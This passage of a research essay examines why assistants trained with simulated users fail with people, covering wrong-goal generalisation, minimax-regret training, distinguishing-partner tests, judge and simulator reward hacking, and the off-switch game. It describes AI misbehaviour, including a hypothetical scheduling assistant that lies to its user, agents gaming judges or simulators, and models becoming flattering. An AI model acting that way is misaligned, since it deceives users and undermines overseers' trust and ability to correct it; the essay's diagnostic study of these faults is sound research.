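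- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. All levels with the cheese in the corner are of this kind.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are of this kind for some C.

A mouse that heads for the corner may reach the cheese on the way, so a good score in one distinguishing level doesn't prove that its goal is the cheese.

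Ordinary training can leave the proxy goal in place because it looks only at the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A mouse that always pursues the proxy goal does as well as possible in all the other levels, so

average return of the proxy-seeking mouse ≥ best possible average − α

If α is 0.005, the mouse loses at most 0.005. Training never reaches the exact maximum, and if it stops within 0.01 of that maximum, this mouse is good enough. Longer training reduces the tolerated shortfall, but only slowly. In a maze where the proxy goal was to reach a dish instead of the cheese, ordinary training at α = 0.001 gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after more than 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

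### Training against the worst case

The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is higher in levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary picks those levels. They then become common, though they were rare in ordinary training.

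Write G(π, Λ) for the average regret of policy π over a mix of levels Λ. If the agent can see everything about the level it is in, some policy has zero regret everywhere. Training that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst case therefore guarantees that

G(π, Λ_use) ≤ max over all Λ of G(π, Λ) ≤ ε

where Λ_use is whatever mix of levels the agent meets later. Its return there is within ε of the best possible. The developer doesn't have to know the proxy goal for this to work, but the adversary must be able to produce the levels that expose it, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

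Real adversaries only approximate this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that stores and replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, and another that also makes small changes to those levels. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1 percent of levels, ordinary training produced the wrong goal, while all the regret-based methods avoided it. The strongest combination used edited levels and an exact calculation of the best possible return. It was robust in all three kinds of maze at every non-zero share of levels with the cheese away from the corner that they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

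The exact calculation was essential in the hardest maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Without it, the adversary had to estimate the best possible return from the best result seen so far. High returns were rare in the distinguishing levels, so its estimates of how much better the mouse could do were too low. As a result, the version with edited levels did worse than ordinary training. The methods also need distinguishing levels. When training contained none, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them.

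### Two controls

By scoring the mice on both goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could tell a wrong goal from an inability to get through the maze.

One control was the *true return where the goals agree*, which was high even for mice that failed when the cheese was elsewhere. The other was the *proxy return where the goals differ*, which scored the mice on reaching the corner, using a reward that was not part of training. The mice that missed the cheese still reached the corner. Both controls use only behaviour, so they avoid the problem found in CoinRun, where the value estimates suggested a different proxy than the actions did.

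The evidence is weaker for keys and chests, where a clean proxy score is hard to define. The researchers instead counted how many keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

Two controls are enough for the mouse because it sees the whole maze, including the cheese. An assistant doesn't see θ, so one that misreads people but builds well will do well where the goals agree and earn a high proxy score where they differ, just like an assistant with a wrong goal. The test for assistants therefore also needs a step in which the developer reveals θ.

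### From levels to partners

The rest of this test applies the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues to partners, which they did not study. Once a developer has fixed a partner's program and goal, both are part of the assistant's environment, so the partner can take the place of a level. A *distinguishing partner* is a test partner with whom the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions. The anti-expert is a distinguishing partner, unlike the noisy expert.

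The minimax guarantee becomes weaker with partners, because the assistant can't see what kind of partner it has. Suppose one partner wants brick and another wants glass, but they act identically until the assistant has committed to a material. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The assistant can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5 with each partner. Now add a third partner whose wishes are easy to read. The assistant could pursue a proxy goal with this partner, lose up to 0.5, and still have the lowest possible maximum regret.

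Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. The permitted shortfall grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and in actual use. People are often unclear about what they want, so this difference could be large. A developer who trains an assistant with minimax regret therefore still has to test the result.

It would also be a mistake to choose partners only because the assistant scores badly with them, because a partner nobody can help is useless for finding a proxy goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had an adversary pick the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the adversary's levels in most runs.

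### Building the test

1. List the simulator's habits, by reading its code or instructions and comparing its sessions with recordings of real people.
2. For each habit, write down a proxy goal that it could have taught the assistant, in the form of a rule that scores actions. Do this before running any tests, so that the results can't suggest the goal.
3. Build a partner that lacks the habit but otherwise acts like the simulator.
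4. Check the partner with two scripted assistants that can see the plan. One should follow the plan and the other the proxy goal. The partner is suitable if the first scores high on the plan and the second scores low.
5. Run the real assistant with the original simulator and with the new partner. Score its actions on both goals each time.
6. Reveal θ and run it with the new partner again.

For the building game, the list might start like this:

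| Habit of the simulated builder | Proxy goal it could teach | Distinguishing partner |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a block only when a wall is too high | Keep walls no higher than the last break | Cuts windows into finished walls |
| Builds each wall from one material | Match the block beside the gap | Alternates brick and glass |
| Stands next to whatever it wants built next | Place blocks near the person | Steps back to look at the house |
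| Stops moving only when the house is finished | Leave the site alone when the person is still | Pauses to think halfway through |

The new partner should differ in only one habit. If it also builds faster or leaves blocks lying around, the assistant may fail because the site is unfamiliar.

When the list of habits to test is long, it makes sense to start with those that are conspicuous in the assistant's input. In the maze with a dish, six layers of the mouse's input showed where the dish was and only one showed the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the six layers to one, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal. Training history may also help in deciding what to test first. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue one object, or two different objects in succession, and looks for a few variables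 that would predict which goal they pursue in new settings.

Each proxy goal needs more than one distinguishing partner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mice in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some mice reached it in most positions but failed in others. Likewise, an assistant may cope with one person who cuts windows but flatten the walls of another who also cuts them.

The scores also need a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as low reward. For an assistant, the idle and random baselines from the restart test also work here, and the scripted assistant that follows the plan provides the upper limit.

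### Reading the scores

One example of a proxy goal is "match the block beside the gap". The distinguishing partner alternates brick and glass and leaves 24 gaps. The plan and the proxy goal require different materials in 22 of them and the same material in the other two. The assistant chooses 20 gaps to fill. The developer scores these blocks once against the plan and once against the proxy goal, adding 1 point for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch. An assistant that picks materials at random averages 0 on both scores.

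Suppose three assistants all did well with the original simulator. These scores are invented to show what each fault would look like:

| Fault | True score | Proxy score | True score with θ revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal-inference error | −12 | 14 | 16 |
| Wrong goal | −12 | 14 | −10 |

The assistant that has lost its ability does no better than chance on either goal. Its score is 2 points higher when it sees the plan, but that is a difference of one block and could easily be luck. The restart test can then show whether unfamiliar states are causing its poor performance.

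The other two assistants get only 4 of the 20 blocks right. An assistant choosing at random would score that badly less than 1 percent of the time, so clumsiness alone doesn't explain their scores. The two score the same until the developer reveals the plan. The assistant that misread the person had taken brick beside a gap as evidence that the plan had brick in the gap too, and it gets 18 blocks right once it can see the plan. The assistant with the wrong goal keeps matching the neighbouring blocks. This comparison is informative only if both assistants learned in training to use a visible plan.

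Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary scheduling assistant that would fail in the same way. It learned to arrange Alice's social life when she always met friends in restaurants. Then a pandemic starts and Alice asks for a video call. The assistant knows she wants this, but it argues for the restaurant and tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Better information about Alice's wishes wouldn't help, because the assistant isn't trying to satisfy them.

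A real test should use more materials than the example's two. With only two, nearly every block that is wrong for the plan matches its neighbour, so the proxy score adds little information to the true score. With six, a block could easily fit neither the plan nor its neighbour, so a high proxy score would be much better evidence of a wrong goal. Random choices among six materials average about −13, so a true score of −12 would then be a sign of lost ability.

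### Mixed cases

Real scores will often fall between the rows of the table. Shah and colleagues give an example from a small grid game, where an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. After the agent had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, but it also collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal between "prefer shields when there are monsters" and "always prefer shields".

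An agent can also reach the right goal while a useless object affects how it gets there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent on grids with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The agent solved its tasks reliably, but objects like the key systematically influenced its behaviour. Recording only whether the agent reached the goal would not have revealed this influence. The paper suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games.

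Suppose an assistant's true score with θ revealed is 4, a little better than chance but far short of the 16 in the table. It may follow the plan in some sessions and match neighbouring blocks in others, or do some of both in every session. The developer should therefore look at individual sessions as well as the average. For example, five sessions at 16 and five at −8 average 4, and whatever else differs between the two groups may trigger the proxy goal.

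An assistant can also show one fault after another in the same session. It may misread the person, build part of the wrong wall, and then get stuck on a site unlike any it has seen. Scoring the early and late placements separately would show a high proxy score that later drops towards chance.

### Proxy goals that nobody listed

If an assistant pursues a goal that isn't on the developer's list, its true score and listed proxy scores may all be low, making it look like it has lost its ability. But its actions should be consistent. If it puts stone in the same gaps each time the developer repeats the session, it is probably not acting at random. A short fixed rule could also produce this pattern, so the developer still has to identify the goal and test for it with new partners.

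A program could help find those partners by varying the simulator's habits and keeping the versions with which the assistant falls furthest short of the reference assistant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a similar search, which edited levels freely, worked even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. A search over partners would also turn up cases of lost ability and misreading, so every case it finds has to go through the full test.

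For some agents, the developer can read the policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In one case study, the agent had to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner and avoid lava that never moved. The developer can read the tree to check whether the goal's position affects the agent's moves, without designing any test levels. This is a good way to catch a proxy that nobody suspected, but it isn't available for an assistant that runs on a large neural network.

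None of these methods can guarantee a complete list. Shah and colleagues note that many things stay constant throughout training, and that any of them could be part of what the agent has learned to pursue. The scheduling assistant's developers, for example, would have had to consider the possibility of a pandemic.

### Why more varied partners do not identify the fault

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest, but did not try, training their agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives. This might well work, but we would still not know what had been wrong. The agent might have gained the ability to find the order by trial and error, the belief that bots can be wrong, or a new goal, pursuing the reward rather than copying for its own sake.

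The same is true of an assistant that does better with real people after training with 50 new partners. These partners create unfamiliar building sites, show the assistant how differently people behave, and penalize some proxy goals, so the training could remove any of the three faults. In the game with monsters, training on episodes of 100 steps stopped the agent from collecting useless shields. The improvement would have looked the same if the fault had been lost ability. Shah and colleagues had good grounds for calling it a wrong goal only because they had already watched the agent collect shields competently.

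A developer can learn more by briefly tuning two separate copies of the assistant, and distinguishing partners can replace the human-like partner in that test. If only the copy trained with distinguishing partners improves, the cause could still be either a misreading or a wrong goal, because training with these partners also teaches the assistant what people's actions mean. The developer should keep an untouched copy of the original assistant, because revealing θ to a retrained copy can't show what was wrong before retraining.

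It is just as hard to draw conclusions if varied partners don't help. The assistant may still have a wrong goal, because the 50 partners may include too few whose behavior distinguishes that goal from the intended one.

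## Applying the tests to language-model assistants

Chat assistants are easier to test than a Minecraft builder in one respect, because a developer can reveal the user's goal by typing it into the conversation. A language model can already read, so it needs no special training to use the goal. The reward is harder to determine because there is no plan to compare a blog post with, so another language model usually judges the post's quality during training.

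### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model, each with a different user simulator. The conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two other language models, acting as judges, read each conversation and a short statement of the user's intent, then scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The judges, their instructions and the training algorithm were the same for every copy.

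There were four simulators:

- *Basic role-play*: a general-purpose model with instructions to act as a user who has a given intent. It also invents the opening message. Most developers who train with simulated users do it this way.
- *Role-play with real openings*: the same, except that the first message comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
- *Role-play with personas*: real openings again, plus a manner such as impatience or careless typing, drawn at random for each conversation.
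- *The fitted simulator*: the same underlying model after further training on the users' side of about 270,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts with real openings.

Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with each of the four simulators and with a fifth, fitted to later WildChat conversations, that none of the assistants had trained with. The scores come from the judges used in training and are shown here out of 100. The last column gives the role-play-trained assistant's improvement over the untrained assistant divided by the fitted-trained assistant's improvement, a ratio like K in the restart test.

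| Simulator at test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with fitted simulator | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 99% |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 87.5 | 81% |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 | 77% |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 | 56% |
| Fitted to later users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 | 55% |

Training an assistant with the basic role-play simulator raised its score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5, but it scored only 72.9 with the fitted simulator. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5 with it. This second assistant also did at least as well as the first with the role-play simulator, which it had not been trained with.

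Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because some simulators make the assistant's job easier. Even the untrained assistant scored 7.6 points higher with basic role-play than with the fitted simulator.

The comparison between basic role-play and the fitted simulator also changes both the opening message and everything the user says afterwards. The assistant trained on role-play with real openings scored 78.2 with the fitted simulator, so real openings account for 5.3 of the 9.6 points between 72.9 and 82.5. With the simulator fitted to later users, real openings account for only 1.7 of the 9.8-point difference.

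### Results by task and by turn

WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, comes closer to ordinary use. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes the next reply. Three language models that took no part in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1 percent of the requirements, the role-play-trained one 53.6 percent and the fitted-trained one 61.5 percent. Role-play training therefore produced about a quarter of the improvement that fitted training did.

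The difference depended heavily on the task. The fitted-trained assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mostly on problem-solving, which neither kind of training changed much. That explanation is plausible, and the result is evidence against a general loss of ability. It doesn't separate a misreading from a wrong goal, because a maths question usually states everything the user wants, and an assistant that favours elaborate prose can still get the answer right.

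Suh and colleagues compared results by turn for the assistant trained with the fitted simulator and the one trained on role-play with real openings. When both talked to the role-play simulator, the gap in their scores stayed about the same at all conversation lengths. With the fitted simulator, both scored lower in longer conversations, and the role-play-trained assistant's score fell more steeply. Suh and colleagues liken this to the way errors build up once an agent faces situations unlike those in its training.

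That would be a form of lost ability, but another explanation is possible. Each point on their curve averages conversations of a given length, and the fitted simulator can end a conversation once its request has been met. Long conversations may therefore be the ones that were already going badly. Starting both assistants from the same recorded third or fourth message would remove this problem.

### The study with 283 people

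Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list and answered a few questions about what they had in mind. They then talked to two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
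| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fitted-trained against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fitted-trained against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

A 20-point improvement in simulation brought no measurable benefit to real people. But the study covered only writing, where the benchmark differences were largest, and its result may not hold for a coding assistant.

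The advantage of the assistant trained with the fitted simulator tended to grow in later turns, while participants continued to pick the role-play-trained assistant over the untrained one around 50 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of accumulating errors than it appears, because the conversation continued from whichever reply the participant picked, so a rejected reply dropped out of the history and couldn't affect later turns.

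### Did the assistant adapt to its simulator?

Suh and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the role-play-trained assistant did well in training by adapting to a narrow range of simulator behaviour rather than by getting better at conversation. If everything it learned had been specific to basic role-play, it should have scored about 61 with the fitted simulator, as the untrained assistant did. It scored 12 points higher, and its gain was almost the same with the simulator fitted to later users. Some of what it learned therefore carried over, though that may have been only a way of writing that the judges score highly with any user.

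People also found the role-play-trained assistant no worse than it was before training. If it had learned a goal contrary to people's wishes, they should prefer the untrained version wherever that goal and their wishes conflict. The even result could still be an average of gains and losses. Participants who preferred the trained assistant often mentioned its complete drafts and clean structure, while others found it stiff and full of bullet points.

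*Lost ability* is therefore the wrong name for what happened, since the assistant never fell clearly below where it started. It may instead have failed to gain an ability that the other copy gained, such as keeping track of a vague request over several messages. In another of Suh's experiments, a copy trained without a simulator. It wrote single replies to real conversations, and the same judges scored the replies. This copy met 61.0 percent of the requirements on WildBench, almost as many as the fitted-trained assistant, though WildBench suits it because the benchmark also asks for single replies. The result fits a failure to gain an ability, but it fits a misreading just as well, because real messages teach an assistant what people mean as well as giving it practice in unfamiliar conversations.

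The fitted simulator withholds information and is often ambiguous, so an assistant accustomed to role-played users might mistake a user's first sketchy request for everything they want. The developer could easily test for this misreading by pasting the participant's chosen topic and answers to the preliminary questions into the assistant's instructions, then asking it to reply again at the points where it lost. As in the building game, the developer should repeat the test with false answers. Suh and colleagues don't report such a test.

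The restart test needs more adjustment, because a chat assistant can't restart with a blank memory when the conversation is its only state. A developer could instead give it the current draft and one clear request that sums up what the user has asked for so far. If the assistant does well with this summary but badly with the original messages, it has the writing skills it needs but handles the conversation poorly.

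Nobody has named a specific wrong goal and scored the assistant on it. The participants' comments suggest a candidate, producing a complete, heavily structured draft whatever the user asked for. A distinguishing partner would be someone who wants two plain sentences. If the assistant keeps giving them headings and bullet points, even after reading that they want neither, that would be good evidence that the goal is wrong, provided that training did not reward the headings.

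*LOGIGEN* (2026) leaves the same question open. It describes agents trained with one language model playing the user, at two levels of randomness in the user's wording. The agent trained with the almost deterministic user earned reward faster but did worse when other models played the user, while the one trained with the more random user stayed robust. *LOGIGEN* calls the first result simulator hacking and suggests that the agent learned to phrase its questions to get favourable answers. An agent that had never practised with other wording would show the same decline, so the agent's questions need checking. If it asks leading questions much more often after training, and they work only on the original simulator, the hacking explanation is more convincing.

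### The judges as a source of error

The training reward came from language models, which may favour long or tidy answers. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to write realistic dialogue, with a small language model as judge. These models learned to write at great length, reaffirm details unnecessarily, ask superfluous questions and repeat earlier turns word for word. A length-based reward led to other tricks. All of these worked less well on a much stronger judge.

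Suh and colleagues used the same judges throughout, so the judges alone can't explain why one simulator produced a better assistant than another. But the simulator could still have influenced their scores, because a judge reads the user's messages as well as the assistant's, and a polite user who raises no objections makes almost any conversation look successful. The judges also saw only a general statement of the user's intent. If it was "write a blog post about learning a language", they couldn't tell from it that the user wanted a short one.

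Some participants found the fitted-trained assistant's responses too long, and one complained about its unnecessary titles, "First Paragraph, Second Paragraph". Both assistants used too much structure, which suggests that the problem came from the judges or the original model, since the assistants shared both. Complaints about stiffness and bullet points were more typical of the role-play-trained assistant, so the simulator probably contributed to those problems.

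If the judges rewarded headings that users disliked, the fault is reward misspecification. The single-reply experiment is some evidence against this as the main fault, because training on real messages with the same judges produced a much better assistant.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The easiest first step is to have the training judges score the replies from the human study, with the participant's intent provided, as in training. If they rate the role-play-trained assistant well above the untrained one while people are evenly split, the judges are rewarding something that people don't value. If the judges also score the two assistants about equally, the behaviour that earned reward in simulation did not appear with people.

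The full experiment would ask new participants to write down specific requirements before they start, such as the length, the audience and a story to include. Each participant would work with the untrained, role-play-trained and fitted-trained assistants, and each assistant would see the requirements in half of the sessions. Different people would then check the final text against the list. The explanations predict the following for the role-play-trained assistant:

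| Explanation | Requirements hidden | Requirements shown | Training judges' scores for the failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Meets few, with no consistent alternative | Still meets few | Low |
| Misreading | Meets few | Meets most | Low |
| Wrong goal | Meets few, but writes well-made structured drafts | Still writes structured drafts | Low |
| Wrong reward | Meets few, but writes well-made structured drafts | May still write structured drafts | High |

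Training two more assistants with the same two simulators but a different reward would make the result clearer. The new reward would be the share of the simulated user's specific requirements that the text meets. If basic role-play then produced an assistant that helps people, the original reward was at fault, or at least too vague to teach what people needed. Suh and colleagues have released their trained assistants and simulators, so other researchers could start from those.

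A newer human study suggests that a role-playing simulator can be good enough if the reward is more specific. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a picture-describing assistant with a prompted language model as the user, and the assistant did help real people. In simulation, training raised the share of hidden details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When it wasn't allowed to ask questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6 percent, about the same as the untrained version's 14.8 percent, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. The result isn't directly comparable with Suh's study because the task was different and the simulated user did little except answer questions truthfully, which left the assistant few habits to exploit.

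### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou and colleagues measured the differences between people and simulators with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. They had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks, always with the same agent. Among the people's messages, 29 percent were short and 15 percent were polite. Among those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, 1 percent were short and 49 percent were polite. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and changed its approach more than twice as often. On an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

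The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators, because the simulated customers were easier to serve. The gap isn't partner overfitting, since Zhou and colleagues did not train the agent with any of these simulators. A developer who finds a 14-point drop between simulation and real use should therefore first check whether an assistant trained another way shows the same drop.

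The second large comparison, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), covers coding and writing. It used a language model to describe how the user behaved in each of thousands of conversations, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. On its measure, 0 means identical behaviour. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.03 in coding and 0.02 in writing. The closest of the 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.25 in coding and 0.41 in writing.

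The larger gap in writing matches Suh's finding that the choice of simulator matters most there. Mehri and colleagues also found that in coding, one simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely produced the terse, businesslike orders that real users give, and invented greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks.

These differences could cause any of the faults. An assistant whose users always give full details gets no practice in finding out what is missing. If its users stay polite when it makes a mistake, it may learn to read politeness as approval. If they always thank it for a finished draft, it may start aiming for finished drafts. A developer can use the measurements to choose which habits to test, but not to tell which of them did harm.

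Some evidence points the other way. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, four annotators who were shown pairs of sessions and asked which had the real user chose the simulated one 46 percent of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. This simulator may be better than most, but people who read one session at a time also can't see that a simulator behaves much the same in every session. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their descriptions of user behaviour, and it distinguished real from simulated users with 91 to nearly 100 percent accuracy, depending on the simulator.

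Many of the 24 simulators behaved alike, especially those from the same family of models, so an assistant that does well when tested with five of them may not have been tested much more broadly than with one. A simulator that is realistic in one kind of conversation may also be a poor partner in another. UserLM-8b, which Naous, Laban and colleagues trained on real users' messages, was one of the most distinctive simulators. Its writing came closest to that of real users, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. In Zhou's customer-service tasks, it ranked well below most general-purpose models, partly because it struggled to follow complicated instructions.

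Both comparisons share a limitation that *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out in Zhou's study. Participants who are paid to pursue a goal can't decide that they no longer want the product. A simulator could therefore perfectly match how they talk and still be wrong about when a real customer gives up. Mehri's real users weren't playing a part, but the simulators still received a fixed goal. Suh and colleagues found that their role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them has almost never had a user leave because it was tedious.

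### Training with more realistic habits

Adding the missing habits to a simulator doesn't reliably fix it. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Using a bigger model isn't reliable either. In Suh's experiments, a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, though a larger fitted model did.

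Practising with difficult users doesn't necessarily prepare an assistant for them. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained some agents with strong simulated users and others with weak ones, then tested each agent with both. On one benchmark, the agents trained with weak users had a smaller drop in performance when the user was weak, but only because they had done worse with strong users. They did no better with weak users than the other agents. Similarly, Pranav M R and colleagues found that their assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9 percent of the hidden details from an impatient user, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1 percent.

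These results are easiest to explain as a missing ability. The assistant needs to keep track of what the task requires and what the user hasn't yet said, and training with a difficult partner doesn't necessarily teach this. The results also show why a developer should compare assistants' scores with the new partner directly, since an assistant's score may drop only slightly because it was already low with the original partner.

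Training the simulator more carefully seems to help. Phan and colleagues built theirs from human conversations and then trained it to show 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine other language models playing the user. It is still unknown whether the advantage extends to people.

### When the simulator supplies the reward

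*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, from October 2026, replaces the outside judge with ratings from the simulated user. Before each message, the simulated user writes an evaluation with its thoughts, its reaction and a rating from 1 to 5, all hidden from the assistant. The assistant trains to maximise the average rating. This needs less than half the computing power, because no separate judge has to read every reply.

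Gemini 3.1 Pro created the simulators' training data by reading real WildChat conversations and guessing what the user had thought of each reply. On 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the smallest simulator, which was used to train assistants, agreed only moderately with their ratings (a correlation of 0.38). A model of the same size without the simulator training reached 0.24.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with different combinations of simulator and reward, then measured the share of WildBench requirements it met:

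| Simulator | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulator | 40.5% |
| Fitted, without private evaluations | Outside judge | 40.6% |
| Fitted, with private evaluations | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Fitted, with private evaluations | Simulator | 41.4% |

The paper presents these results as consistent with Suh's, but the simulator mattered much less here. With an outside judge, replacing role-play with an ordinary fitted simulator added 0.8 points. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fitted simulator added 5.1 points over role-play with real openings. The experiments differ in many ways, including the judges and the size of the simulators. One difference that might matter is that the newer method rewards every reply, while Suh's judges gave one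 score for the whole conversation. Until someone tests the newer assistants with people, it is too early to assume that fitted simulators always have a large advantage.

When the simulator also supplies the reward, a failure is harder to diagnose. Replacing the simulator changes both the partner and the reward, so a developer can't tell which change caused an improvement. The developer can separate the two by using one simulator to write the user's messages and another to rate the replies, and replacing only one at a time, as is partly done in the table.

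A wrong goal also becomes harder to establish, because that diagnosis requires the training reward to have been correct. The private evaluations cover only faults that a user could notice. If the assistant says something false and the user can't tell, the conversation can still receive a 5. An assistant that learned to sound convincing in this way would be doing what training rewarded.

A good match with human ratings before training doesn't rule out such problems. As an invented example, suppose a simulator adds one point to its rating whenever a reply contains headings, people don't care about headings, and 5 percent of the replies in the validation data have them. If the simulator's ratings otherwise have a standard deviation of 1, the bonus lowers their correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to about 0.39, a drop too small to notice. But training can lead the assistant to put headings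 in every reply, which raises the simulator's average rating by almost a point without making the replies any better.

The usual checks on simulators may miss this kind of bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulator so that it gave one agent more favourable feedback. None of the three evaluation methods the paper examined detected the change, even though it affected the agents' scores and ranking. Developers should therefore collect human ratings again after training, using the trained assistant's own replies.

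Simulated ratings may be more useful for comparing whole assistants than for rewarding single replies. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models, then repeated the experiment with a simulated version of each person. The simulated people ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real people. They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer in a particular conversation, which is the information an assistant needs in order to learn from each reply.

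Real people's ratings are not a perfect reward either. Zhou and colleagues compared participants' judgments with τ-bench's automatic check of whether the final database is correct. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. The check may have been too strict, since a task can have more than one good solution, but a customer can also leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong booking. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and that people rewarded both in short conversations. An assistant with these habits would win a study like Suh's, and a developer who counted only wins would not notice the problem.

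## What each diagnosis does to the safety argument for assistance games

An assistant that fails with real people does less harm if it lets them stop it. The main safety argument for assistance games is that the assistant has a reason to let the person stop it, because it serves the person's goal and is unsure what that goal is, while the person knows. A goal-inference error weakens this reason, a wrong goal removes it, and lost ability can keep the assistant from acting on it.

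The argument starts from the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which requires that the robot always aim to maximise reward *for the human*. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, then worked out when such a robot would let a person switch it off. Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, built his book *Human Compatible* (2019) around the same idea. Its principles are that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should ultimately learn about them from human behaviour. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the off-switch problem as the core of the problem of controlling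 AI.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action, such as finishing a wall at its present height. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

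If the person always chooses correctly, waiting earns U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so neither acting nor switching off can do better. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is almost sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

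People make mistakes, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that covers any pattern of mistakes. Take a simple case, in which the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, p is above one half, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε (epsilon) either way. Then

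acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

deferring is worth 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10p − 10ε

The expected payoff of deferring minus that of acting is 10(1 − p − ε), where p is the robot's confidence that its action is right and ε is the person's error rate. Deferring is therefore better when ε is below 1 − p. For example, a robot that is 80 percent sure of its action should defer to anyone who errs less than 20 percent of the time.

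The two kinds of mistake don't matter equally. Suppose the person stops a good action with probability ε₁ and lets a bad one through with probability ε₂. Deferring beats acting when

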